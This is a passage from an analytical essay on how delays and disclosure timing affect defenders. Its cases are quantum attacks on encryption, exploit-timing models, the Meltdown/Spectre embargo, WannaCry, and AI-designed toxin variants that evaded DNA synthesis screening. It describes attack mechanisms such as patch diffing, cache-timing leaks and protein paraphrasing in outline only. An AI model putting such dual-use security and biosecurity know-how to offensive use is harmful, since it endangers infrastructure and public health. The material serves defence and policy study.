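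Even if the machine arrived at the latest date in that forecast, late 2033, a message an agency sent under the old encryption in late 2030, just before its deadline, would stay secret for only about three years. Less important systems could still be sending messages the machine can read in 2034. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" because of harvesting. Meeting the deadline can protect only data sent after the switch, so agencies with long-lived secrets need to switch well before it.

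### What Google withheld in March 2026

Estimates of how large a quantum computer attackers would need have fallen quickly. Researchers measure its size in physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. These make frequent errors, so hundreds may be needed to form one reliable logical qubit. In 2021, Gidney and Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key might take 20 million physical qubits, and Schrottenloher reports that Gidney has since lowered the figure to one million. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that reduction came from better algorithms and the rest from better use of the hardware.

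On 31 March 2026, Google announced a similar reduction for elliptic-curve keys. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates, could break a 256-bit key in a few minutes. One version of the attack needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long it takes. Another needs up to 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. Long and colleagues cite a separate estimate of as few as 10,000 physical qubits for neutral atoms, a different type of hardware. No machine that can carry out either attack is known to exist.

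Google published the size and resource requirements of its quantum circuits, the sequences of operations that carry out the attack, but kept the circuits themselves secret. It instead released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Defenders would learn how soon they might need to migrate without attackers getting instructions.

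About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described flaws in the software behind Google's proof. The flaws had let the security firm produce a valid-looking proof that it had a better circuit when it did not. Google fixed the software, and the flaws did not affect its scientific claims.

Google's design stayed secret for two months. Schrottenloher then published an open design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer gates. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains how this happened so fast. Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier, and the proof was a compromise after colleagues questioned whether he should publish it. But the key step was a more efficient way to multiply, which Google had already described in a paper on another algorithm four months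 before the announcement. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and made the connection. In early April, a participant in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on a NIST mailing list, compared Google's figures with published work and found them "not so surprising".

Gidney now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a solution but keeping it secret draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it easier to find. The announcement also identifies the people a determined attacker could threaten or bribe. He thinks Google's paper has already led directly to plans for a public contest to improve these circuits.

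Later work improved on Google's figures. More than a hundred people and their AI agents took part in ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve point addition, the main step in the attack. By 26 July their best circuit had half Google's score on a measure that multiplies qubits by gates, although Long and colleagues caution that the two circuits do not perform exactly the same task. That month, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the whole attack to 835 logical qubits but required about 2 billion gates. In November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited a design with at most 28.2 million gates, well under half of Google's lowest figure.

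Withholding the circuits probably did little harm to defenders, who still got the cost estimates they needed for planning. It also seems to have done little to hinder attackers, who cannot run the circuits without a suitable machine and can record messages without knowing how the circuits work. The secrecy could have gained time only if it had lasted until somebody was ready to build the machine.

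### Why an attacker might strike early

An attacker with a working exploit faces a different choice about timing. Using the exploit may reveal it, and the target can then fix the flaw. Saving it for a more important occasion is also risky, because someone may find and fix the flaw first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

The exploit's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it this year. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it. The attacker knows both probabilities and how much is at stake this year, but for future years knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The best policy is to use the exploit whenever the stakes reach a threshold, T.

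Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. A gain next year is worth only a fraction w of the same gain today. The value of the exploit, V, is then

V = q × (G + wSV) + (1 − q) × wPV.

The first part covers the years in which the attacker uses the exploit, gains G and may be able to use it again. The second covers the years in which the attacker waits and hopes that it survives. Solving for V gives

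V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

In Axelrod and Iliev's main example, a die roll determines each year's stakes, from 1 to 6. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the exploit halves its chance of surviving, so S = P/2. The best threshold depends on Persistence as follows, and the chance of use is the chance that a roll meets the threshold.

| Persistence | Best threshold | Chance of use in the first year | Value of the exploit |
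|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 83% | 4.87 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 67% | 6.52 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 50% | 7.69 |

An attacker whose exploit will last can wait until the stakes are high. If the exploit will probably stop working within a year, the attacker should use it immediately, even when little is at stake. High Stealth also favours early use, since the attacker can probably use the exploit again.

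In discussing the market for exploits, Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for flaws, each exploit is more likely to lose its value before its owner uses it, so owners will use their exploits sooner. They do not directly discuss announced defences, but a public promise to repair a whole class of flaws next year should have the same effect on anyone who holds an exploit for one of them.

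Suppose the announcement cuts Persistence from 0.9 to 0.1. In the die example, the chance of an attack this year rises from 67% to 100%. The increase is larger if a few occasions matter far more than the rest. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other assumptions unchanged, the attacker's best threshold at a Persistence of 0.9 is 16, so the chance of an attack this year is only 33%. The announcement would again raise it to 100%.

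The defence is still worth having. In the original example, the exploit's value to its owner falls from 6.52 to 3.66, and the average number of uses falls from about 1.7 to just over 1. But the remaining attacks come sooner and may arrive before the defenders are ready. An announcement is therefore most dangerous when it comes long before the protection and attackers already have working exploits. Defenders can reduce the danger by preparing quietly and installing the protection soon after announcing it, but only if few people need to take part.

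The effect also depends on who holds the exploit. A thief who sells stolen card details has much the same opportunity each year, so the thief's best strategy in the model is to use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Announcing a defence therefore gives the thief little reason to hurry. A government saving an exploit for a war has much more reason to use it sooner than planned.

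Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with several real cases. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four previously unknown flaws. Any of these might have been discovered at any time, so the attackers had reason to hurry. The worm was also well hidden and escaped detection for 17 months. Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but it was easy to detect, and the company finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute its timing to Iran's wish to show quickly that it was not passive.

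They think China chose badly in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare-earth metals to pressure Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. China supplied 97% of the world's exports and could probably have kept that power for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. The first use of Window likewise showed the enemy what to defend against.

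These cases illustrate the model but do not test it well. Axelrod and Iliev judged the stakes, Persistence and Stealth after the events, and for Stuxnet all three favored early use, so that case cannot show which of them mattered. The model also has only one decision-maker, which leaves out a defender who changes plans in response or a rival who might strike first.

The model gives defenders a reason to distrust a quiet period. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's vulnerability by the attacks that occur when little is at stake, since a capable attacker may be saving its best exploits. If nobody attacks during a delay, attackers may lack the capability, or they may have it and be waiting.

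Governments cannot keep the move to post-quantum cryptography secret, because millions of organisations have to take part. Attackers need a quantum computer more powerful than any that exists today to break the encryption being replaced, but they can start collecting encrypted traffic earlier. They know from the American deadline that much of the government's most valuable traffic will be harder to read after 2030, so they have a reason to record as much as they can before then.

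## Why do defenders need so long to act on a warning?

Replacing a country's encryption takes years, but even one faulty piece of software can take months to repair. Defenders have to verify the report, then design, test, ship and install a fix, steps usually split among several organisations. The fix must not break anything customers rely on, whatever combination of hardware and software they use. Every company that builds the faulty component into its own products has to ship a patch too. A large organisation then has to find its affected machines, test the patch and schedule restarts.

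An attacker only has to learn where the flaw is, write an exploit and find one machine that still has the flaw. Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales* that mistakes also do attackers less harm. A defender's bad patch can stop a hospital's computers. In testimony to the US Senate, Art Manion, then a senior vulnerability analyst at the disclosure centre CERT/CC, advised operators of industrial control systems not to install updates without significant testing (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

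Attackers can also need a long time to act. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The arguments for defenders include that attacks take time and that an attacker must get through every layer of defence. Withers notes that sophisticated attacks need months of planning. The attackers who can act quickly are mostly those who will accept any victim, such as criminals seeking ransoms.

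### What a patch reveals

To find a flaw from its patch, attackers use a tool that compares the old and new versions of the program. Nearly everything is identical, so the few changes stand out. Suppose the new version checks the length of an incoming message before copying it into memory, and the old one did not. The attacker learns that the old version mishandles long messages, and can crash it with one, then try to turn the crash into an exploit.

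Attackers can start working on an exploit the same day users can start installing the patch. A vendor can describe a security fix vaguely to slow attackers down, but that gives users less reason to install it quickly.

In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before there was a patch, and three more exploited them after patches shipped in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The later groups may have learned from the patches, the publicity or the earlier attacks.

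### Seven months to repair the world's processors

When a flaw affects only the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the kernel's developers normally keep it secret for 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to slides from Kernel Recipes (2019), a developers' conference. The embargo on the Meltdown and Spectre flaws lasted seven months because so many companies had to help fix them.

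Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leave traces in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker's program can make the processor fetch a memory location that depends on the value of a secret. The program then times how long each possible location takes to load, and the fastest one reveals the value. Attackers could read passwords and encryption keys this way. Manion thought cloud customers were particularly at risk because strangers' programs run on the same machines.

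The chip makers had to change microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, while Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux developers changed their operating systems. Fully removing most of the flaws still required new chip designs. Intel (2018) told Congress that it mainly sells components, so it needs its customers' help to get updates to users.

In the Meltdown and Spectre case, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, alerted the chip makers on 1 June 2017 and extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018. *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (TechTarget, 2018) and *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Kernel Recipes, Intel and Edge, 2018) give dates for the spread of the news.

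| When | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team |
| August | Microsoft and Apple |
| Around late October | Leading Linux kernel maintainers |
| End of November | Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux |
| Around Christmas | Developers of the BSD operating systems |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, US-CERT and CERT/CC |

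Some of the delay came from coordination between companies rather than from engineering. Google's response team lost 45 days because the chip makers assumed that Project Zero, which is part of Google, had already told the company. The companies worked separately at first, and SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown/Spectre backstory* (2018) reports that their lawyers had to settle an agreement before the companies could all meet. At that meeting, in early November, a Google engineer explained his fix for one of the flaws to competitors. TechTarget reports that Eric Doerr of Microsoft called it a turning point. The repair effort did not include web browsers until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack through a browser was possible.

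### How the secret slipped

Linux developers work in public, so they had to publish their defence against Meltdown before the embargo ended. They gave the plausible explanation that it strengthened an existing protection. But the change slowed computers down, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, usually resists such changes. When he accepted this one, outsiders guessed that something serious was wrong. *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (Willison, 2018) quotes an observer who recognised "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Just after Christmas, an AMD developer submitted a Linux patch whose description nearly revealed the flaw.

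Other researchers were finding it on their own. A team at Graz University of Technology finished a working exploit on 3 December and reported it to Intel, which already knew and asked the team to keep quiet, according to Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). By early January the press was reporting a flaw in Intel's chips. Google (2018) published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned, because it thought the speculation had raised the risk of an attack.

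### Who paid for the early end

All About Circuits reports that many engineers were still testing patches they had expected to release on 9 January. *Addressing Meltdown and Spectre in the kernel* (Corbet, 2018) reports that the main Linux kernel still had no defence against Spectre on 5 January. The developers had not worked on that defence in public, because even mentioning speculative execution would have given the flaw away. Some of the patches they later published did not fix what they were supposed to.

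Smaller cloud companies had no warning. Scaleway, Packet, OVH and others set up a shared chat channel to pool what they knew, and more than 25 providers eventually joined, according to Digital Journal. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* quotes a Packet executive as saying his company was "playing catch up". Divio, a small hosting company, kept its customers' sites running but switched them to read-only. Three weeks later, its operating system still lacked some of the fixes.

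The volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were also left out. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, complained that Intel did not let the Linux teams talk to one another until the last week of December, so each team produced a different solution (Slashdot's *Intel Blocked Collaboration On Spectre/Meltdown Fixes, Says Linux Kernel Developer*).

Companies that had warning also made mistakes. Manion lists Intel updates that made computers unstable, a Microsoft update that stopped some AMD machines from starting, and a Meltdown patch for Windows 7 that let any user read the system's protected memory and take complete control of the computer. Even the patches that worked slowed busy servers. He suggests that individual users might gain little security from installing the patches.

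The embargo still helped many people. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on kernel security, said in the discussion Edge recorded that if the news had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix. When it did break, the largest companies had patches ready for most of their customers, so c in the earlier arithmetic was close to zero for those customers. c was much higher for customers of a company like Divio, which could not begin work until January, although Divio could use what others had already finished.

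### What the Senate hearing established

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on Meltdown and Spectre on 11 July 2018, its chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the American government before 3 January, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). The committee had confirmed that the Chinese company Huawei knew of the flaws in advance. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* (2018) adds that Intel had told two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Lenovo, and that it declined to testify. The senators worried that China's government could have learned of the flaws first, but they produced no evidence that it had used them.

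Intel had already defended its choices in a January letter to the House of Representatives. It said it had told only companies that could help protect users, and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It argued that telling more people would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. The Linux developers' experience counts against the first claim, since Cook said their work seemed to speed up once the right maintainers knew.

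Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but too focused on preventing a leak. He wanted the companies to warn governments and the operators of critical services, if only so that the news would not surprise them. Even a short notice period might have failed in this case, because Microsoft's programme for warning some governments gives them five days' notice of a disclosure, and this secret came out six days early.

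Arm changed its practice before the hearing. In extracts collected by *Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"* (2018), its representative testified that Arm had briefed the Department of Homeland Security on a later variant of Spectre before it became public.

### The price of telling more people

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to include everyone. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Manion or the companies.

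Suppose n parties each have to prepare a fix, and nobody publishes until all of them have finished. Each takes 30 days on average, independently of the others, and the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a party still at work needs another 30 days on average, however long it has already spent. With n parties working, the first finishes after an average of 30/n days, the second 30/(n − 1) days after that, and so on, until the last one takes a further 30 days alone. Therefore

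average wait for the slowest = 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) days.

If each of n parties has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Parties | Average wait for the slowest | Chance that all finish within 90 days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 88 days | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 135 days | 8% | 39% |

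Going from 10 parties to 50 adds about seven weeks to the embargo and makes a leak four times as likely. The last column understates the risk of a leak because it gives each party the same 1% risk however long the embargo lasts. If each party's risk is instead 1% for every 30 days, the chance of a leak is about 25% for 10 parties over 88 days and 90% for 50 parties over 135 days.

People left out of the early warning still have to do their work after the flaw is published. If only 10 of the 50 know, they can publish after 88 days on average, but the other 40 start work that day. The slowest of the 40 needs another 128 days on average, and by then attackers know about the flaw too. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because latecomers can often adapt a finished fix, as some did with Meltdown.

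In practice, some parties are more likely to leak than others. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, which suggests a risk well below 1% each. Doerr was surprised that thousands of people had kept the chip flaws quiet for six months. When the secret did get out, the strongest clues came from a project that had to work in public, so the number of people who know may matter less than how much of their work outsiders can see.

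Coordinators can reduce the risk of a leak by telling people about a flaw in stages, so that those told later have less time to reveal it. Manion would start with the companies that make the faulty part, then tell those that build on it, and only in rare cases add major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Christopher Robinson of Red Hat pointed out that not everyone needs the full technical details. A hospital, for example, could set aside staff for an urgent update without knowing what it fixes.

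### WannaCry and the patch that people did not install

The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files over a network. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, after the NSA had reportedly warned it about the flaw, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to copy itself between machines. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including machines at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, the French carmaker Renault and the American delivery company FedEx. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and the service cancelled an estimated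 19,000 appointments.

Anyone who installed the patch within a month was protected before the exploit became public. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which had a patch from the first day. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP, however, and released the patch to all XP users only after the attack began.

English hospitals had also received a specific warning. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that health officials told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but had no formal way of checking whether they did. The health service looks like one of Swire's hierarchies, yet its officials could not make sure that trusts complied.

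The attack itself was a much more visible warning, but it still did not reach everyone. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, the NotPetya malware used the same exploit. It started with Ukrainian businesses, spread around the world and did over $10 billion of damage, according to Withers. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to enter patched ones, so a company that had updated nearly all its computers could still lose most of them.

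### How long do repairs take now?

The 2025 report from Edgescan, a company that tests its customers' systems for weaknesses, found that known flaws of high or critical severity took an average of 74 days to fix. Claw Times (2026), which cites the figure at second hand, adds that companies with more than 1,000 employees never fix 45% of the vulnerabilities in their systems, though "never" probably means not within the period Edgescan studied. These figures come from Edgescan's customers, who pay for testing and may be more careful than most companies.

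Attackers have become much faster. Google's threat intelligence group measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, which is negative when exploitation comes before the patch. Help Net Security reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google Cloud's security company Mandiant, estimates it at −7 days for 2025.

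The average time from patch to exploitation can be −7 days even when attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, if they exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7 days. This may partly explain why Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the patch came first in most of the cases they could date.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long flaws take to appear in the American cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 sells security services, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but Google's figures show the same trend.

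According to AlgeriaTech (2026), attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 data breach report and in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, so its cases are not representative of all breaches.

Edgescan's 74 days is an average over all serious flaws, including many that nobody ever attacks, while Google and Rapid7 count only flaws that somebody did attack. The gap between Edgescan's 74 days and Rapid7's 5 therefore doesn't show that a typical flaw leaves an organisation exposed for more than two months. According to Rapid7, attackers exploited 0.8% of disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022, so an organisation can improve its security a lot by installing a few patches immediately and the rest later. Choosing those few is getting harder as AI finds more flaws, and Claude Mythos Preview has already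 left software maintainers with a backlog of repairs. CISA's catalogue helps, but it lists a flaw only after attackers have started using it.

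## What does a delay achieve if no defence is ready to deploy?

The value of a delay depends on how far along the defence is. The Meltdown embargo gave companies time to write patches, whereas English hospitals already had a patch against WannaCry and only needed to install it. For some threats, nobody knows of any defence.

| State of the defence | What defenders still have to do | What a delay can give them | Example |
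|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Distribute and install it | Time to reach everyone who needs it | The patch against WannaCry |
| Known in principle | Build and test it, then distribute it | Time to finish the work | Patches for Meltdown |
| Unknown | Find one | Time for research that may fail | Recognising a dangerous protein that resembles no known one |

A threat can move from one row to another. Post-quantum encryption, for example, was once known only in principle and is now ready to distribute.

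A delay shortens the time defenders are exposed only if they use it to prepare. Suppose defenders need 300 days to build and install protection, and attackers would be ready on day 30, but a delay holds all of them back until day 300. If defenders start on day 0, they finish on day 300 and are never exposed. If they wait for the first attack before starting, they finish on day 600, after 300 days of exposure. They would have been exposed for just as long without the delay, from day 30 to day 330. The delay still spares anyone attackers would have hit between day 30 and day 300, but defenders are no better prepared when the attacks begin.

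The same is true of research into an unknown defence. Suppose a well-funded programme has a 20% chance of finding one each year. A three-year delay then gives it a 49% chance of success. If nobody funds the work and the yearly chance is 2%, the same three years give a chance of about 6%. (All these numbers are invented.)

### A screening flaw that companies repaired before it became public

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids whose sequence determines how it folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. A researcher who wants a particular protein usually orders DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The company's software compares the requested DNA with sequences from known toxins and viruses, and staff check that the customer is legitimate.

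In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biological security. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI design tools could get a dangerous protein past software that looked for similarity to known sequences. The tools could propose a different sequence that should fold into much the same shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning.

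Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin, a plant toxin, on a computer. Two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, screened the designs and missed up to 100% of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Horvitz and Wittmann described the result in an internal report dated 27 October 2023. They then told a few trusted contacts, including people in the American government, using a procedure borrowed from the emergency teams that handle software flaws.

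In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the main screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. But a fix made for ricin might not work for anything else, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the number of designs at about 76,000. In about July 2024, after roughly ten months of confidential work, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and the updated software.

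*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, first described the flaw publicly in December 2024. The consortium's members therefore had about a five-month head start over anyone who learned of the flaw from the preprint. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the internal report.

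### How much did the patches catch?

Before the update, the screening tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form, but their results on the redesigned versions varied widely. Some tools caught hardly any of the redesigned versions most likely to work. After the update, the tools caught an average of 97% of that group.

The 97% depends on computer predictions of which designs were likely to keep their function, since the team made no dangerous proteins. Some of the missed designs may be useless, and some that the predictions ruled out may work. Companies also check their customers, which can stop a design that passes the software. The 97% is therefore not the chance of stopping an attack. A later laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated software while keeping the protein working.

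The whole effort took longer than the seven-month Meltdown embargo, but the first fix came within a week or two. It helped that the makers of a few screening tools could write the update and synthesis companies could install it without their customers having to do anything. Synthesis was also a good place for a check. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit group that took part, points out that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

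We can't tell how well the secret would have held against determined attackers. The design tools were public throughout, so a skilled person could have discovered the same flaw during the ten months of work. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, argued that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included. The team may also have been lucky to face few attackers, if any. James Diggans of Twist told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, whereas most software companies face many more attacks on their products.

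### Who can see the withheld data?

The first fix took much less time than the decision about what to publish, which Wittmann says took the team between a year and a half and nearly two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some of the experts consulted wanted full openness so that others could check and extend the work, while some feared this would give attackers a guide. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

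The team's answer was to publish the paper and put the most sensitive material under the control of IBBIS. It asked how much each item would help someone who could already assemble the public tools, and sorted the material into three tiers:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening caught
- the computer code for the whole process

Applicants must state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. An expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality, while rejected applicants are told why and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and the scheme allows material to be released once it is no longer dangerous.

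This arrangement keeps detailed instructions from most people while letting some people who could improve the defence see them. But outside researchers who might have built better screening had to wait until October 2025 for the details, because the preprint left out much of what the *Science* paper later included. The preprint's limited data still seem to have been useful. Alexanian says that researchers who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which contained little evidence.

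### When the patched software stops working

The patched software still looks for resemblance to known proteins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that it works against the design tools in wide use today. It will fail if future tools can produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. The alternative is to predict what a protein does, and perhaps to combine that with information about the customer and other orders. Researchers have begun developing such methods, but none is ready to deploy, and nobody knows how well they could work on short pieces of DNA.

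Defenders have an idea for countering this later threat, but no defence. Keeping the first flaw secret for longer would not have helped them, because they need research and need to know how fast the design tools are improving. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that one open-source tool released in December 2025 is about ten times faster than its predecessor. Diggans would like the Microsoft study repeated every six months, since the tools it used were already two years old when *Science* published it.

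The patches also help only where someone screens DNA orders. Many American companies do so voluntarily, and in 2026 members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to require it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter in June asking Congress to act that session. Laboratories with their own DNA-making equipment don't have to order from a company, but Diggans told AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that American policy encourages makers of that equipment to vet their buyers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worries that attention to software flaws distracts from states' secret weapons programmes.

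### Banks that went on accepting voices

Some banks let customers identify themselves over the phone by speaking a set phrase, which software compares with a stored recording. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. The company decided not to release it widely and called for banks to phase out voice authentication. Banks could replace it with methods they already had: passwords, one-time codes and approval through a mobile app.

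Attackers did not need Voice Engine either, because the start-up ElevenLabs had opened a voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's announcement. The following month, Joseph Cox, a reporter at *Vice*, used it to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The bank replied that its voice check was optional and safer than asking customers questions about themselves.

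In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers. He named none and gave no figures, so his remark doesn't show how many had stopped. It is unclear how many still accept one in 2026, but any that do have had more than three and a half years since Cox's test to stop.

Withholding Voice Engine had an h close to zero in the earlier arithmetic. A year after announcing the model, OpenAI had still not released it generally, but anyone who wanted to clone a voice could use another tool. Only the warning was useful, and it set no deadline and did not oblige banks to act.

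Microsoft gave the synthesis companies something more specific, thousands of designs that their own software had missed, and the wider industry later received a fix it could install. Lloyds had also seen its own system fail, so a convincing demonstration was evidently not enough in that case. I suspect much of the difference came from how disruptive the remedy was. Updating screening software changes nothing for honest customers, while a bank that drops voice checks has to move its customers to another way of proving who they are.

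### What else can defenders prepare?

Deploying a working defence is only one way to use a delay. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change an AI capability or who can get it, such as staged release, from measures that reduce the harm once people have it, which it calls adaptation. Adaptation can act before somebody misuses the capability, before the misuse succeeds, or before successful misuse does its full damage. In the table, the power grid examples come from the paper, and the bank examples apply the same scheme to voice cloning.

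| Type of measure | What it does | Attack on a power grid | Fraud with a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes misuse harder or more costly to attempt | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Prosecution of voice fraud |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to succeed | AI tools that find and patch flaws | Refusing to accept a voice as proof of identity |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after an attempt succeeds | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Holding large transfers for a day, refunding victims |

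These measures involve different people and take different amounts of time. Diplomats may need years to negotiate an agreement on prosecution, while a hospital can buy a generator without waiting for them. The generator also works whatever caused the power cut, so the hospital doesn't have to know how the attack will happen. That makes remedies especially useful when nobody has found a defence. They make each day of exposure less harmful, though they don't shorten it. If backup systems halve the daily damage, 90 days of exposure do as much harm as 45 days without them.

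Some harms have no good remedy. Nobody can make a stolen secret confidential again, and compensation does little for people who die in an epidemic. For harms like these, defenders have to use the delay to work on avoidance and defence.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, put it in place and measure whether it works. They recommend staged release because it gives society more time for this cycle and lets developers watch how a limited group uses a model. They also explain why putting a response in place often fails even when experts know what to do. The people who have to act may not understand the danger, their organisations may lack money or skills, or several countries may have to act together.

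### Does a delay make defenders complacent?

Institutions often put off preparing until they have seen some harm. If a delay prevents early, small attacks, it may also remove the reason to prepare, and the first attack may then be a large one. On this view, it would be better to let a capability spread while it is still weak, so that people learn from minor losses.

The effect depends on how complacent defenders become. If they always wait for the first attack, they lose exactly as much time as the attackers do, so c is 1 and the delay leaves their exposure unchanged. The delay does harm if it also makes them postpone work they would otherwise have done. In the earlier example, attackers are ready on day 30 and defenders on day 120. A perfect 60-day delay moves the attackers to day 90. If the defenders relax and finish 90 days late, on day 210, their exposure grows from 90 days to 120.

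Banks' continued use of voice authentication is weak evidence for this objection. Voice cloning was already public, so the banks that carried on were slow to act on a known danger rather than relying on OpenAI's restraint.

The synthesis companies are better evidence that defenders can prepare before harm occurs. They updated their screening because researchers showed them a specific failure in a harmless test, even though almost nobody had tried to misuse their services. Bernardi and colleagues also describe how two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

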